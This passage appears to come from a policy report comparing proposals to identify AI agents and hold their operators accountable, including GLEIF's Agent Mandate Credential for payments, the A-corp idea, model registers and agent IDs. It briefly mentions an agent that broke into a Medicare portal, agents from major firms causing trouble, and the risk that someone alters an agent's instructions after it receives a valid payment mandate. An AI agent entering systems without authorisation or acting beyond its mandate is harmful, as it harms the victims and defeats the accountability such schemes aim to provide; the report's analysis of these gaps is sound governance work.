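GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an Agent Mandate Credential that would show which organisation is behind an agent and what that organisation has allowed the agent to do. It would extend the vLEI, a signed credential that people use to prove they act for a company.

1. The company has an LEI and a vLEI, and its chief financial officer has a credential that confirms the officer's role.
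2. The officer issues a mandate to the agent, listing what it may do, how much it may spend, whom it may pay and when the mandate expires.
3. The agent sends a payment instruction to the bank or payment firm together with the chain of credentials, from the company to the officer to the agent.
4. The payment firm checks each signature, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and that the payment is within its limits, and then pays.

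GLEIF reasons that an agent's identity is hard to define because an agent is a changing bundle of models, tools and data, while a company is much more stable. The paper draws on the work of Thomas Hardjono of MIT, who counts five parties with separate obligations in a typical agent payment: the customer, the AI provider, the cloud host, the payment startup and the bank. The credential would at least establish which company authorised the agent.

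Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, argues that the law already settles most questions of responsibility and that companies lack only a way to prove who authorised what. On payments, however, Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) concludes that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, and that nobody has worked out how to divide responsibility among the layers of control.

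These views conflict less than they appear to. A company that lets software operate its bank account will usually find it hard to blame the software, which supports Kech. But a bank also needs to know whether it may treat the agent's instruction as the customer's own, which is the lawyers' concern. A signed mandate would be useful evidence either way. GLEIF accepts in its paper that a court might still decide that advance permission from a human was not enough.

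The technical questions are also open. The contributors have not decided whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to sub-agents or whether a person has to authorise each one. Revocation also takes time to reach everyone. Suppose a payment firm updates its list of revoked mandates every ten minutes and an agent makes 50 payments a minute. If the company revokes the agent's mandate just after an update, the agent can still make 500 payments before the next one.

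GLEIF runs the system it recommends, and every company that wanted such a credential would need an LEI. Some of the paper's contributors come from Curvy Protocol and Terminal 3, which sell related technology, and one of the paper's examples is Terminal 3's product. These interests don't make the design wrong, but another identifier could serve the same purpose, such as the European Unique Identifier, which DORA accepts as an alternative to the LEI.

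The working paper doesn't represent GLEIF's official position, and GLEIF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Organizational Identity* describes the credential as a proposal that nobody can yet obtain. A related prototype, Agent-Anchor, lets a customer check during a call or chat that an agent represents the company it claims to. It was a runner-up in a GLEIF competition in December 2025 (Kech, 2026, *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*) and is not on the market.

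### A company run by AI

The other proposals would identify a person or company behind the agent. Arbel and colleagues would also hold the agent, or a group of agents, accountable. They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run, with the same legal powers as an ordinary company.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate. Its owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AIs. Only actions that carried the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's. Every A-corp would need identifiable human owners, so contracts and loans could be traced to them, and they could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

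Arbel and colleagues think human responsibility will not be enough because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews, so they want the law to influence the agents directly. An AI needs money and computing time to achieve almost any goal, so a fine on the A-corp would make it harder for its managers to get what they want. The managers would therefore avoid breaking the law and choose carefully which other AIs to trust with the certificate. A-corps that chose badly would lose money and close. In time, each surviving A-corp would act like one agent with consistent goals, even if it consisted of thousands of short-lived copies.

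This is a theory about agents that can own things and plan for years, and nobody has tested it. A more immediate problem is that the certificate helps with contracts, where the other side can ask to see it, but not with break-ins. The agent that entered the Medicare portal didn't need anybody to recognise its authority. If an A-corp's agent did the same without using the certificate, the A-corp would legally have done nothing, and the victim would need some other way to connect the agent to the A-corp. An A-corp could also have very little money, like any other company. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough and that governments would have to require A-corps by law.

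### The same six questions for each proposal

The LEI and the ownership registers have been running for years, and their record helps in judging how the new identifiers would work. In the tables, "IDs for running systems" includes signed web requests.

| Proposal | What the code refers to | Who must enrol | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model register | A model or family of models | Developers above a threshold | A government office |
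| Hash and registry | One exact set of weights | Whoever a regulator chooses | Software, at checkpoints that a regulator sets |
| IDs for running systems | One session or agent | Nobody, but services may ask | Mostly the company that runs the agent |
| AICID | One AI author | Nobody, but journals may ask | The registry, through an ORCID login |
| Agent Mandate Credential | One agent's permission from one company | Nobody, but payment firms may ask | A vLEI issuer, for the company and its officers |
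| A-corp | A company that AIs run | Whoever the law requires | A registry of A-corps |

| Proposal | What keeps the entry current | What happens without an entry | Does it lead to someone to sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model register | The developer confirms it twice a year | Nobody may legally use the model | Yes, the developer, though only officials see the details |
| Hash and registry | Comparison with the registered file | The regulator decides | Only if the registry records an owner |
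| IDs for running systems | Updates by the company that runs the agent | Services may limit access | Usually that company, which may know the user |
| AICID | The operator decides | The AI may pass as a human author | Yes, if the ORCID belongs to a real person |
| Agent Mandate Credential | Expiry dates and revocation | Payment firms may refuse the agent | Yes, the company |
| A-corp | The AI managers' interest in protecting its assets | Its actions have no legal effect | Yes, the A-corp and sometimes its owners |

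Companies have enrolled in past schemes when they lost something by staying out. They got LEIs, for example, when India's lenders and the EU's investment firms required them. The model register and the A-corp have strong incentives built in, because an unregistered model would be illegal to use and an uncertified contract would be worthless. Uptake of the other schemes depends on whether banks, journals and websites decide to require them.

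A check can also leave a company's ownership unverified. Britain's identity checks on company owners don't test whether they own the company, and LEI issuers often can't confirm a holder's parent company. The Agent Mandate Credential would have the same problem. It would correctly show that a certain company authorised the agent, but that company might be a shell with no assets and no parent in its LEI record.

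GLEIF's design might stay current more reliably than the LEI. More than a third of active LEIs have lapsed, often without consequences for the company, but an expired mandate would stop the agent from paying, so the company would notice at once. However, vLEI issuers require a current LEI, so companies with lapsed LEIs would have to renew them first.

Twice-yearly confirmation seems too slow for a model register because models and their owners change so often. SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor in August 2026. If a developer confirmed its entry in July, a similar sale in August might not appear until January. New York's law handles this better by requiring a new statement when a model's owner changes.

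The model register is also of limited use to anyone seeking compensation, because it identifies the developer, who may be several companies away from the service that caused the harm. McKernon and colleagues want the register to include information about deployers, but a government would struggle to list everyone who runs a downloadable model.

### Three difficult cases

The next table applies the main schemes to an anonymous nudification app such as Clothoff, a coding model that a company built on another developer's weights (as Cursor did with Composer 2), and a fine-tuned model that someone downloads from a re-upload and runs at home. It leaves out AICID, which covers only people who write papers.

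| Scheme | Anonymous nudify app | Rebranded coding model | Re-uploaded fine-tune on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model register | Probably nothing, since image models may be below the threshold | Officials find the company, and the original developer if both register | At most, the developer of the original model |
| Hash and registry | Nothing unless police seize the server | The new model gets its own hash, with no automatic link to the original | No match after fine-tuning, and nobody outside can see the file |
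| IDs for running systems | Nothing, because the operator won't attach an ID | The company, and the original model if the documentation names it | Nothing unless a service asks for an ID |
| Agent Mandate Credential | Nothing, but a payment firm could refuse to deal with the app | The company, but not the original model | Nothing, because no company is involved |
| A-corp | Nothing | The company, if it has to use an A-corp for its agents | Nothing |

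The schemes work best for the coding model, which has a known company behind it. Most of them would still not reveal its original developer unless the form had a compulsory field for the base model and somebody checked the answer. On Hugging Face, the field is optional and nobody checks it.

IDs would put useful pressure on the nudification app if many businesses refused to serve it without one. But banks and card companies already have to identify the businesses they pay, and Clothoff still operated for years. Another credential would help only if it closed whatever gap such operators use now, and they could still ask users to pay in cryptocurrency.

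No scheme solves the problem of identifying someone who runs a model on a home computer. This gap is serious because, according to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A scheme could identify that person only when the model contacts someone else, for instance to open an account or make a payment, and the other party asks for an ID.

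Chan and colleagues suggest a service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates automatically. This would keep honest users from being locked out but add little to accountability. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address but not who the applicant is, so a similar ID could show that two messages came from the same agent without revealing its owner.

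### Costs, privacy and false confidence

Open-source developers have reason to worry about the rule against using unregistered models. The threshold exempts small developers from registering, but everyone who downloads a model would need to know whether it should be in the register, which could be difficult when volunteers upload so many modified copies. A student who fine-tuned a registered model might also not know whether the result needed its own entry.

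McKernon and colleagues reply that their register would cover only the most advanced models and would mostly ask for information that developers already have. Their idea of model families could solve much of the remaining problem if minor variants could rely on the original model's entry. A foreign developer might still forbid use in a country to avoid registering there, just as the EU's rules allow developers to exclude the EU. The register would also burden companies beyond the paperwork if cautious ones, unsure of the rules, stopped using small open models.

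Agent IDs could place a different burden on volunteers. If banks and websites required them, people who run their own models might have to pay a large company to run an agent for them. This is why Chan and colleagues don't want services to exclude agents without IDs. But the more services let those agents do, the less reason anyone has to get an ID.

The privacy objection is strongest for agents that work for one person over a long time. A permanent ID would let websites recognise the agent wherever it went, as advertising cookies do with browsers. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the agent and, through it, the user. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies could rank users by their agents' records and that a government could force an operator to reveal who was behind an ID.

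One proposal is to show different information to different people. A website might see a code and the name of the company that runs the agent, while only the authorities could get the user's name. Car number plates work similarly. Changing the code often would protect users better but make it harder to connect an agent's actions across sites, which an investigator of the scam calls would want to do. A signature that identifies only the operating company avoids most of this difficulty, and would have been enough in both of the 2026 incidents.

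People may also trust an agent because it has a valid ID, but an ID shows who is behind an agent, not whether the agent is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to identify, and their agents still caused trouble. Criminals could also steal an ID and commit crimes in somebody else's name. Chan and colleagues fear that innocent users would then face false accusations without the money or expertise to defend themselves, and say that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive.

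A thief can't use signed credentials like GLEIF's without the secret key, but could steal the key too, so the company needs a quick way to revoke the credentials. GLEIF's working paper leaves open how to prove that the agent now running is the version the officer authorised. Someone could alter the agent's instructions after it received a valid mandate, and the payment firm would still see a correct chain of signatures. The firm would know which company to contact, but the signatures would give it no reason to stop the payment.
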